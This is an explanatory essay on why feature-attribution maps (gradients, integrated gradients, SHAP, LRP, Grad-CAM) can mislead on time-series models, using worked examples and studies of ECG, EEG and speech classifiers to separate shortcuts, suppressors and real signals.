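# Why feature-attribution explanations can mislead on time series data

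## What an attribution map on a time series is, and what it claims

Feature-attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered to that output. Researchers developed most of these techniques for photographs and text, where the parts are pixels and words, and later applied them to time series, where the parts are measurements at successive moments. A cardiologist or plant engineer usually sees the scores as coloured bands over a heart trace or sensor log. Often the coloured stretches mean nothing to them, and it is unclear whether the fault lies with the model, the scores or the expert's expectations.

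### Time series, models and maps

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order. A univariate series has one channel, such as one lead of an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity). A multivariate series has several channels covering the same period. The models discussed here are classifiers and forecasters. A classifier scores each of several categories, such as normal rhythm and arrhythmia, and outputs the one with the highest score. A forecaster takes the series so far and outputs its next values. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) describe deep neural networks as the state of the art for such work, and their opacity as a major drawback in fields like medicine and autonomous driving.

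An attribution map gives one score to each time point, or to each combination of channel and time point. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) describe the general form in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Given an input of N values and one chosen output, a method computes N contributions, and the map arranges them in the shape of the input. Red usually marks points that raise the output, and blue marks points that lower it. A map can hold thousands of scores. In *Time to Focus*, a benchmark of attribution methods on time series by Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), a heartbeat of 140 points gets 140 scores, while an input with 144 channels and 62 time steps gets 8,928.

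An attribution map applies to only one of a model's outputs. The heartbeat dataset has five classes, so one heartbeat has five maps under any one method, and a point that raises the score for one class may lower it for another. A forecasting model can have even more maps, because each predicted value has its own. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) gave the forecasting model TimesFM a window of 512 points and had it predict up to 128 steps ahead, so a single window can have up to 128 maps under one method.

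### How the methods compute a score

Write f(x) for the output under study and xₜ for the measurement at time t. The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xₜ, which is the slope of the output with respect to that one measurement. It answers the question "if this value rose a little, how fast would the output change?" One backward pass through the network yields the slopes for all points at once. (Many saliency maps show only the absolute value, which hides whether a point pushes the output up or down.)

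A slope can miss an input that matters, because a model's response can level off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Gradient times input, xₜ × ∂f/∂xₜ, turns a slope into an amount. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a linear model that forecasts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the money in investment A plus 10 times the money in investment B. With $100,000 in A and $1,000 in B, the gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more in B. Gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the final capital comes from A. Both rankings are right, because where to invest and where the money came from are different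 questions. On a signal, multiplying by the input also tends to give tall points large scores partly because they are tall.

An amount of credit is always an amount compared with something. In the investment example the comparison is with having put in nothing. This reference input is the baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues defend the need for one by pointing to ordinary blame: people who hold a cause responsible tacitly compare what happened with what would have happened in its absence. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts at the baseline b, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

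IGₜ = (xₜ − bₜ) × (average of ∂f/∂xₜ on the straight line from b to x)

Each score here is meant to measure how much of the change in output between baseline and input that point accounts for. The scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. For the function that levels off, with a baseline of 0, the average slope between 0 and 2 is ½ and the distance is 2, so x receives the full credit of 1.

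Sundararajan and colleagues take an all-black image as the natural baseline for photographs. Time series rarely have such an obvious baseline. Zero is an ordinary ECG reading and a real temperature. Mercier and colleagues rescaled their data to a mean of zero before training, so a "missing" point in their all-zeros baseline had the average value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, lists other common baselines, including random training examples and references built for the type of input, each of which defines "absence" differently.

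Occlusion replaces a point with its baseline value, runs the model again and records the drop in output, f(x) − f(x with xₜ replaced by bₜ), so it needs no gradients. This shows what would happen if that point alone were missing, which is what most people have in mind when they ask what mattered. Analysts often blank out a whole window at a time, and the window's width affects the scores. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the scores concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were larger.

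Removing one thing at a time also fails when two points can stand in for each other. Take f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) with both values at 1 and a baseline of 0. Removing either point changes nothing, so occlusion scores both at zero, although the output depends entirely on the pair. Shapley-value methods, of which SHAP is the best known, deal with this by averaging. Start from the baseline, put the actual values back one by one in some order, and note how much the output changes when point t goes in. Then average that change over every possible order. In the example each point gets ½. With v(S) for the output when only the points in the set S have their actual values, and d for the number of points, the score is:

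φₜ = Σ over all sets S without t of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S) ]

The score measures how much a point adds on average across every possible combination of the other points. Computing it exactly for d features takes 2ᵈ evaluations, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. A heartbeat of 140 points would need roughly 10⁴² evaluations, so working software samples a small fraction of the combinations.

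Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the output value and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit i receives a share of the relevance R of every unit j above it, in proportion to what it fed into that unit through the weight wᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ

LRP keeps the total score the same from layer to layer, so the map shows how the output divides among the inputs, with the shares set by the network's weighted sums. Its results can be close to those of the gradient methods, though the procedure looks very different. Ancona and colleagues proved that a standard version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

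Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters along the time axis. It traces the output back only to the last convolutional layer. If Aₖₜ is the activation of filter k at time t in that layer, Grad-CAM averages ∂f/∂Aₖₜ over time to get a weight αₖ for each filter, computes max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖₜ), and stretches the result to the length of the input. The map marks the parts of the series that activated the filters favouring a given class. It omits evidence against the class because the formula sets negative values to zero. It also loses fine detail. In the network that Mercier and colleagues adapted for time series, the layers up to the last convolution shrink the time axis sixteenfold, so a Grad-CAM map of a 140-point heartbeat would be based on about nine numbers.

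### Three maps of one small model

A model with three time points can show how much an attribution depends on the question being asked. Let f(x) = x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ and the input be (4, 1, 0). The output is 4 − 2 + 0 = 2.

| Method | Question | Point 1 (value 4) | Point 2 (value 1) | Point 3 (value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change if this value rises? | 1 | −2 | 3 |
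| Gradient times input | How much does this value add, compared with zero? | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1, 1) | How much does this value add, compared with one? | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Point 3 is the most important point on the map, irrelevant, or strongly negative, depending on how it is scored, and all three results are correct. Raising point 3 from 0 to 1 increases the output from 2 to 5, as the gradient predicts. Replacing it with zero changes nothing because it is already zero. Relative to a baseline of ones, point 3 is lower by 1, which reduces the output by 3. The baseline (1, 1, 1) also produces an output of 2, so the scores in the last row must sum to zero, and they do.

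The rows of the table disagree only because they compare the input with different things, not because the methods have different formulas. Ancona and colleagues proved that on a linear model, gradient times input, LRP, occlusion and integrated gradients all coincide if the baseline is zero. Here they all give (4, −2, 0), as do Shapley values. With a baseline of ones, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give (3, 0, −3).

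Real models are not linear, so the choice of attribution formula also affects the result. For f(x) = min(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. The choice of baseline still matters too. For f(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that a correct calculation of integrated gradients gives (½, ½) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0).

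No matter which method produces it, an attribution map has only one number per point, which is too few to record how the points act in combination. Ancona and colleagues found that, for the methods they studied, the scores can correctly predict the effect of removing any group of points, whatever its size, only if the model behaves linearly.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two senses in which an explanation can be good, using the terms that most of the field now uses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A neural network's "reasoning process" is hard to pin down. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses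 a more workable definition, in which a faithful explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. An attribution map is therefore faithful if its scores reflect what the output depends on, and plausible if the highlighted points agree with what an expert regards as a good reason.

A map can be plausible without being faithful. A program that colours each point by its height, without using the model, would return the map (4, 1, 0) for the input (4, 1, 0). An engineer who looks for events in the peaks may find that map sensible, but the program would return the same map for a model that ignores the first two points. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a case with text, in which a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because they can recognise the bad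 outputs by their nonsensical highlights, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

A correct explanation can also look wrong. The gradient map (1, −2, 3) describes the three-point model exactly, but someone who takes a reading of zero to mean that nothing happened will object that the largest score is on point 3, where the reading is zero. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes realistic cases where a model depends on surface textures in images or on overfitted features, so a correct explanation of it looks wrong to a person. Any measure that grades explanations by their agreement with human knowledge will then give the correct one a lower score.

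The plausible but unfaithful map is probably the more dangerous of the two failures, because nobody has a reason to question it. Jacovi and Goldberg make this point about a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but false explanation for it. Shanklin and colleagues mention a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis is based on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful map could lead that clinician to rely on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons.

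Faithfulness is also more a matter of degree than the definitions suggest. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation and must lose information, so it should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input. Testing a map also requires first deciding what it claims. Shanklin and colleagues show that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they trace this partly to differences in the claim each test checks. In the three-point model, for example, the gradient map is perfect as a claim about small changes, but if it is read as a claim about how much the output would drop if a point were set to zero, it predicts a drop of 3 for point 3, where the true drop is 0.

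### Why a photograph is easier to check than a signal

Most people's intuitions about attribution maps come from photographs. A viewer is reassured if a map for the label "dog" covers the dog, but has a specific reason to worry if it covers the grass. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also picked out pixels on a leaf. Anyone can see that it is a leaf and ask whether the model uses leaves to recognise butterflies.

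The viewer has checked only whether the map is plausible. A tidier map is not necessarily a better one, as Ancona and colleagues found with a network that recognises handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients put high scores on the empty middle, which looks like a clever reason to call it a zero, while the occlusion map looked scattered. But when they deleted pixels in order of score, the occlusion ranking had more effect at first, and integrated gradients had more effect only after about 20 deletions. A photograph does let the viewer name the highlighted thing, and the name suggests a hypothesis that someone can test.

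The parts of a raw signal are usually hard to recognize by eye. Rojat and colleagues observe that people understand a photo or a sentence at once but are not used to seeing temporal data as a curve, so they suspect that judging explanations by eye has less potential for time series. The ECG is relatively easy to interpret because cardiologists have names for its parts, such as the R peak, the tallest spike of the beat, whereas few people could name what samples 212 to 219 of a vibration signal show.

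Kechris and colleagues point to a deeper difference between photographs and signals. Overlapping sources in a signal add together, whereas an object in a photograph hides whatever is behind it, so each pixel carries information about a single object. They studied a model that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor on the wrist, where every reading mixes the pulse with interference such as arm movement. Nobody can tell from a high score on one reading whether the model relies on the pulse or the interference, which is what they wanted to know. The time-domain map for TimesFM was no more helpful, because it mostly highlighted the last few points before the forecast.

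Drawing the maps adds to the difficulty, because a line plot is mostly empty space, while a photograph has room for colour on top of each pixel. Schlegel and Keim (2021), in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, review workarounds such as colouring the line, colouring the background and showing only the scores without the signal. They judge the resulting heatmaps hard to interpret even for experts. Very high scores often sit right next to very low ones, whereas a reader expects a model to have learned a pattern with some duration. *TimeREISE* (2022), which proposes an attribution method for time series, similarly argues that noise that is acceptable in a map over an image can leave a map over a signal with little information.

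When an expert rejects an attribution map of a time series, the reader has to decide whether the model depends on the wrong thing, the map is wrong about what the model depends on, or the model has found something real that the expert doesn't know about. The human-trust gap, the distance between what a map presents as the basis for the model's prediction and what experts accept as meaningful, can look the same in all three cases. The first may call for retraining the model, the second for discarding the map, and the third for revising the expert's opinion, so a wrong guess could mean throwing out a sound model or keeping a bad one.

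## Why models use parts of a signal that experts do not recognise

If a faithful map looks wrong to an expert, the model may depend on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. It may use a suppressor, an input that contains no information about the label but helps the model cancel noise in another input. Or it may have found a real sign of disease that cardiologists do not recognise.

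### Shortcuts in the recording conditions

Every recording contains traces of the machine, the room and the day it comes from. If a hospital records most of its sick patients on one machine, those traces predict the diagnosis, and ordinary training doesn't stop a model from using them. Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious body language (*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, 2024).

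Classifiers detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of speech recordings, as Jouaiti and Ma note in *All I Hear is Noise* (2026). They ran the same check on five other clinical speech datasets, comparing a classifier trained on only the silent parts with one trained on the full recordings. On TORGO, which contains speakers with and without dysarthria (a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control), one version of the classifier reached an F1-score of 0.90 from silence and 0.87 from the full audio, where 1 is perfect. On a dataset in which everyone stutters, they had the classifier predict where each recording was made, and it again scored higher from silence (0.89) than from the full audio (0.85).

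Results differed on other datasets. For smartphone recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, the same version scored 0.46 from silence and 0.74 from the full audio. The TORGO result is also shaky, because the dataset has only 15 speakers, so a fifth of them is three people. Silence may also contain some medical information, since a microphone can pick up breathing.

Shapley values were useful for investigating the TORGO classifier because they ranked loudness features highest, and loudness depends on the microphone's position and settings. After Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness of the recordings, the classifier still scored 0.83, and features describing the voice's frequency content ranked highest instead.

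An attribution map for an ECG can look sensible even when the network relies on a shortcut. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) examined a network that sorts single heartbeats into five categories with 95.3% accuracy. For a normal beat, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the QRS complex, the group of sharp deflections around the R peak, which is where a cardiologist would look. But when they redistributed the same scores over frequencies instead of time points, a large share went to frequency zero, which is the average level of the signal. The average was the highest-scoring component in 44.3% of test beats. They concluded that the network relied on the average instead of the features that cardiologists consider.

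That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. As with gradient times input, a large average gets a large score partly because of its size. Shifting the average and observing the output would have shown whether the conclusion was correct. Vielhaben and colleagues did have that kind of evidence for a shortcut they created by adding noise to every training recording of the spoken digit zero. The resulting model classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit.

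In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) devised a more direct test for shortcuts and applied it to PTB-XL, a public collection of about 21,800 German ECGs. At one site, 82% of the ECGs from one common machine were normal, compared with 29% from another, so a model that recognises the machine can make a good guess at the diagnosis. They took existing networks that turn an ECG into a list of numbers and trained two small classifiers on those numbers. One learned from the original data, and the other from the same recordings reweighted so that machine and diagnosis were unrelated.

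They then tested both classifiers on the same held-out recordings, first with the original link between machine and diagnosis and then with the link reversed. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. If D is a classifier's AUROC with the original link minus its AUROC with the reversed link, the measure of reliance is:

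G = D(classifier trained with the link) − D(classifier trained without it)

G was 0.023 for the network ECGFounder and 0.060 for CLEF-Small. It was 0.00007 for a pair of machines with almost no link to diagnosis, so the procedure does not find shortcuts everywhere. The effects for the two networks are modest, and the machine's electronics may not be the main cause, because the machine used also correlates with the year of recording and the mix of patients. A classifier given only age, sex and recording year had a G of 0.061.

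Identifying the machine from a network's internal numbers does not prove that a classifier uses this information as a shortcut. The machine was easier to identify from ECGFounder's internal numbers than from CLEF-Small's, but the classifier built on CLEF-Small relied more on the machine's identity.

Mussabayeva and colleagues also planted a shortcut in electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity). An EEG measures voltage relative to a reference, and the same recording looks different under different references. They trained classifiers on data in which one reference was associated with abnormal recordings, and G rose to between 0.20 and 0.22. Changing the reference flipped the classification of 44.5% of recordings, compared with 13.8% for the classifier trained without that association. Removing the reference information fixed the problem but changed the ordinary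 test scores by less than 0.002, so those scores would not have revealed the shortcut.

A classifier can use time as a shortcut within a single EEG session. In a block design, researchers show all the pictures of one category in a row. Electrode readings drift slowly over a session, so a classifier could tell the categories apart by detecting when each reading took place. Critics argued that such classifiers were accurate only for this reason. In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), the team they criticised granted that drift can inflate accuracy, but could reproduce the critics' results only by deliberately contaminating their own data with drift and training on one subject at a time. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of the accuracy comes from drift.

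Filter settings are a plausible source of shortcuts, but the evidence is weaker. *Electrocardiogram-based mortality prediction in patients with COVID-19 using machine learning* reports that the participating hospitals used ECG machines with different filters, which could have biased the model. The researchers normalised the data from each hospital as a precaution, but did not show that the model had used differences caused by the filters.

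Treatment also leaves traces in the signal that a model can use. *Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms* describes models trained on ECGs from 14 hospitals. When the researchers left patients with pacemakers and similar implants out of the test data, AUROC for VT (ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm) fell by 3.2%, while the average over all conditions barely changed. Doctors give many patients with VT an implanted defibrillator, so the model may sometimes have detected the implant instead of the disease.

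### Suppressors

A faithful map can look absurd even when the model works perfectly. Suppose one sensor records the signal of interest plus some slow drift, and a second sensor records only the drift:

x₁ = signal + drift

x₂ = drift

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces suppressors with an example in which x₁ is the signal to be predicted plus drift, and x₂ is the drift alone. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which cancels the drift and recovers the signal exactly. With a signal of 1 and a drift of 5, the input is (6, 5) and the output is 1. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output to 6. The model therefore depends heavily on x₂, although x₂ alone contains no information about the signal.

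As with any linear model, the methods that compare the input with a baseline agree when that baseline is zero. Their scores change with the drift even when the signal and the output stay the same:

| Signal | Drift | Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | (6, 5) | 1 | (6, −5) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | −2 | (−1, −2) | 1 | (−1, 2) |

Every score is correct, but an engineer who knows that the second sensor records only drift will find the first row strange. The last row will seem stranger, because the drift appears to be evidence in favour and the real signal evidence against. A baseline of (5, 5), meaning the same drift with no signal, would change the first row to (1, 0), which looks sensible, but choosing that baseline requires knowing how much of the reading is drift.

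A model can use one part of a signal as a reference for interpreting another, even within a single channel. On an ECG, the height of the ST segment means little without a zero line, which a flat stretch elsewhere in the beat can supply. If an attribution map highlights that flat stretch, it may seem to highlight nothing. Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with several channels, in which a model detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to subtract noise.

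The argument goes back to a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Haufe and colleagues, who showed that even the weights of a simple linear model can mislead in this way. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general version. Their first input contains the label plus noise, and their second contains only noise. If the two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the weights of the best classifier satisfy:

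w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

The second weight is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated. With the noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 that Wilming and colleagues use in their plots, a correlation of 0.8 makes the two weights almost equal in size.

They then derived the scores that various methods would give. The gradient assigns importance to the suppressor. So does permutation importance, which shuffles one input across examples and measures the loss of accuracy, and so does a simple version of pixel flipping, a common test of faithfulness that removes inputs and measures how much worse the model performs. Removing a suppressor does make the model perform worse, so this type of test cannot distinguish it from an input that carries the signal. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports a benchmark in which many popular methods performed poorly for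 the same reason.

Whether it is an error to credit x₂ depends on what importance means. Wilming and colleagues count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, which x₂ is not, so by their standard any credit for it is an error. If a map is supposed to show what the output depends on, it should credit x₂. This second standard is the right one for judging faithfulness, but many people who look at a map want to learn about the disease, and credit for a suppressor like x₂ misleads them.

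Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for that purpose. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

In the two-sensor example, the output equals the signal, so x₁ gets a score equal to the variance of the signal. If drift and signal are independent, x₂ gets a score of zero. These scores show where the signal is, but no longer show which inputs the model uses. Someone who unplugged the second sensor because of its zero score would get an output of 6 instead of 1.

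Suppressors also affect non-linear models. Gjølbye and colleagues combined two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, with noise d to form three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best model uses (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), whose slope with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, so the gradient assigns importance to the noise whenever the two signals differ. Two other popular methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, also assigned substantial importance to the noise. PatternLocal, their own extension of the covariance idea, reduced this almost to zero, but it needs representative training data, and their main tests used synthetic images and brain scans with artificial lesions, not time series.

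### Real signals that experts cannot see

Some of the strongest evidence that ECGs contain more information than doctors can read comes from models whose predictions can be checked against another test. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) reviews a network that looks for a weakly pumping heart, which doctors normally diagnose by ultrasound. The network reached an AUROC of 0.93 on more than 52,000 test patients. Patients it flagged despite a normal ultrasound were more likely to develop the condition later. In a randomised trial in primary care, giving doctors the network's results led to more new diagnoses within 90 days.

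The best-documented disagreement between such a model and human readers concerns age. In *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) used ECGs from about 1.56 million patients in a telehealth network in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. They trained a neural network on 85% of the patients to estimate age from the raw trace. On patients held back from training, its estimates were off by 8.4 years on average.

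The errors were related to patients' death rates. Lima and colleagues compared patients whose "ECG-age" was more than 8 years above or below their real age with patients whose ECG-age was closer. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare death rates between groups, adjusted for age and sex. A ratio of 1.79 means a 79% higher death rate.

| Patients | Number | ECG-age over 8 years too high | ECG-age over 8 years too low |
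|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out telehealth patients | 218,169 | 1.79 | 0.78 |
| ELSA-Brasil (public servants) | 14,263 | 1.75 | 0.74 |
| SaMi-Trop (patients with Chagas disease) | 1,631 | 2.42 | 0.89 (not significant) |
| Held-out patients with normal ECGs | 80,679 | 1.53 | 0.66 |
| ELSA-Brasil, normal ECGs | 7,691 | 1.63 (borderline) | 0.91 (not significant) |

Adjusting for high blood pressure, diabetes and smoking made little difference to the link between high ECG-age and risk of death in the full cohorts. Among ELSA-Brasil participants with normal ECGs, the higher risk was no longer statistically significant after this adjustment, but only 19 people in the high-ECG-age group had died. *Age prediction from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning* lists three other studies that link excess ECG-age to mortality.

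A shortcut is still possible in principle. SaMi-Trop is not a fully independent check, because it recruited its patients through the same telehealth network that supplied the training data. ELSA-Brasil is more independent, and its full-cohort results are close to the original ones. It is hard to think of a recording artefact that would predict death equally well in both groups.

Lima and colleagues then tested whether doctors could tell which of two ECGs the network had given the higher ECG-age. They assembled 134 pairs of normal ECGs, each from two people of the same age and sex. In nearly every pair, one person's ECG-age was more than 8 years too high and the other's was more than 8 years too low. Three doctors independently picked the trace they thought had the higher ECG-age, and the majority choice was taken as their answer. This answer was right 64.4% of the time in the first stage,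 62.2% in the second, when the doctors learned the correct answer after each pair, and 45.5% in the third, when they again had no feedback.

These percentages amount to 77 correct answers out of 134, or 57%, which is not significantly better than chance. The experiment was too small to show that doctors see nothing, since a true accuracy anywhere from about 49% to 66% would fit the result. With about 45 pairs in each stage, the drop in the third stage could also be due to chance. But the doctors clearly did not see most of what the network was using, and one round of feedback didn't teach them to.

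The same doctors saw saliency maps in a separate exercise with 50 other pairs of normal ECGs, so the maps did not help them with the 134 pairs. Blue disks on each trace showed the absolute gradient at each point by their size. Each doctor independently suggested that the maps disproportionately highlighted slow parts of the trace, such as the P wave (a small bump before the QRS complex) and the T wave (a broader bump after it).

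A separate analysis by frequency found that components between 8 and 15 Hz mattered most. This range doesn't fit the doctors' description very well, because the QRS complex also has much of its energy there (Vielhaben and colleagues put its broad peak at 8 Hz). Lima and colleagues say their analysis is far from sufficient to explain the model completely. There is good evidence that the network found something real, but researchers have only a rough idea of what it was.

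### Heat maps for a model that infers sex

Doctors do not know how to tell a patient's sex from an ECG, but neural networks can do it fairly well. Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, wanted to know whether heat maps would show doctors how. They adapted an existing network by training it on 5,000 ECGs from PTB-XL. It was right for 74% of the test ECGs (80% of normal ECGs and 71% of those from patients with a heart attack). They used Grad-CAM to make 919 maps of correctly classified ECGs.

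Two practising physicians examined a sample of the maps in recorded interviews. Neither was a cardiologist; their experience was in general practice, internal medicine, diabetes and hormonal disorders. Without knowing the patients' sex, each also wrote an assessment of 15 maps from the normal ECGs that the network had classified with the most confidence. Neither could find a feature of the heartbeat that the maps consistently highlighted. They had expected the maps to highlight the same part of every QRS complex, but the maps usually did not. Their confidence in the network fell after they saw the maps.

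Among the maps for women, 93.3% were almost entirely dark blue, the colour for low importance, compared with 60% for men. The physicians suggested that the network had learned male patterns and classified an ECG as female when it found none. The dark maps may instead come from Grad-CAM itself, which sets negative evidence to zero. If the maps explained a single output that rises for men and falls for women, the women's maps would tend to be dark no matter what the network had learned.

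Storås and colleagues think the problem is more likely to lie in the explanation method than in the network. They note that other networks trained on the same data for the same task have exceeded 84% accuracy, and that an earlier study using Grad-CAM had found a consistent feature, the downslope of the R wave. Their maps may also have been too coarse. The last convolutional layer had only five units, so they had to use the one before it, and the network's input was ten seconds of signal instead of a single averaged beat.

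All of this is reasonable, but the study did not test whether the maps were faithful to the model. The physicians could have reacted the same way if the maps misrepresented a good model, if they accurately showed a model that had learned noise from poor recordings, or if they accurately showed a model using a real sex difference spread over many beats. The study shows that a map can lower physicians' trust in a model without giving them a good reason to trust it less.

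### How to tell the three cases apart

If an attribution map is faithful, researchers can distinguish a shortcut, a suppressor and a real signal by testing whether a classifier can predict the label from the highlighted part alone, and whether it still can when the recording conditions no longer correlate with the label.

| | Predicts the label by itself? | Still predicts it when recording conditions change? |
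|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Yes | No |
| Suppressor | No, although the model does worse without it | No |
| Real signal | Yes | Yes |

In the three-input example from Gjølbye and colleagues, x₁ contains one of the two signals but predicts nothing by itself, because the label depends on both signals together. An input should therefore count as a suppressor only if it also fails to predict the label when combined with noise-free versions of the other inputs that carry signal.

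The usual approach to the second observation is to test the model at a new hospital. The 14-hospital study did this for its two largest hospitals, training each time on the ECGs from all the others. Average AUROC rose by 1.38% at one and fell by 1.34% at the other, which is evidence against a shortcut specific to either hospital. But this test would not detect a shortcut common to every hospital, such as an implanted defibrillator.

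A large drop in performance at a new site is also ambiguous. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to detect a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. Every patient in one training source had the disease, and the organisers assumed that nobody in another, from Germany, had it, so recognising the source would have helped a model in training. The score was the share of infected patients that a model placed in its top 5%. The median score was 0.279 on the validation data, 0.236 on similar patients recorded with different machines, and 0.100 on ELSA-Brasil, where the machines were different and fewer patients had symptoms. Both shortcuts and harder cases could explain part of the fall.

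Mussabayeva and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by reversing the link between recording conditions and disease on the same recordings, so the patients stayed the same. This method works only if the recording conditions are documented and each machine has recorded both healthy and sick patients. The German source in the competition's training data had no known cases, so nobody could reverse its link with the disease.

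## What expert disagreement does and does not show

The checks that separate a shortcut from a suppressor or a real signal all require a faithful map. A cardiologist looking at a coloured heart trace rarely knows whether the map is faithful, so if it puzzles them, the fault could be in the model or the map. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, points out that looking at the map more closely cannot show which is at fault.

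### Four kinds of map

A map can be faithful or not, and plausible or not. Each combination invites its own mistake.

| Map | Example | What an expert may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | The model uses the P wave, and the map highlights it | The prediction is correct, or the model reads the P wave as a cardiologist would |
| Faithful but implausible | The model uses a flat stretch, and the map highlights it | The map is broken (when the model really does use a shortcut), or the model is broken (when it uses a suppressor or an unknown sign of disease) |
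| Unfaithful but plausible | The model uses interference from the recording machine, and the map highlights the P wave | The model has learned some cardiology |
| Unfaithful and implausible | The model uses the P wave, and the map highlights a flat stretch | The model is unsound |

Even a perfect attribution map shows only which part of the trace a model uses, so the model can use the right part and still measure the wrong thing there.

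An unfaithful but plausible map can harm more than one patient. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that poorly designed explanations could spread false knowledge among their users. A doctor who keeps seeing the P wave highlighted may become more confident that it indicates a certain disease, even though the model never used it.

### The case for listening to the expert

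Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko (2026), in *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations*, point out that an explanation can be faithful to a flawed model, stable and quick to compute, yet of little use to the person who has to act on the model's output. They want explainable AI (XAI) to prioritize alignment with human reasoning and domain knowledge over describing the model. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) reaches a similar position by arguing that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful.

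*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also counts plausibility as desirable because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further and reports that users never asked to understand how an algorithm works. But it acknowledges that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful to the model, true, or valid in the user's field.

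These arguments are incomplete because acceptance is only a benefit if the model is good enough to justify it. A better argument is that experts' judgments reflect knowledge of the world. Clinical guidelines, for example, draw on physiology and on patients whose outcomes doctors have followed. A model that predicts well probably uses some of the signs in those guidelines, so an attribution map that shows none of them is a reason to investigate.

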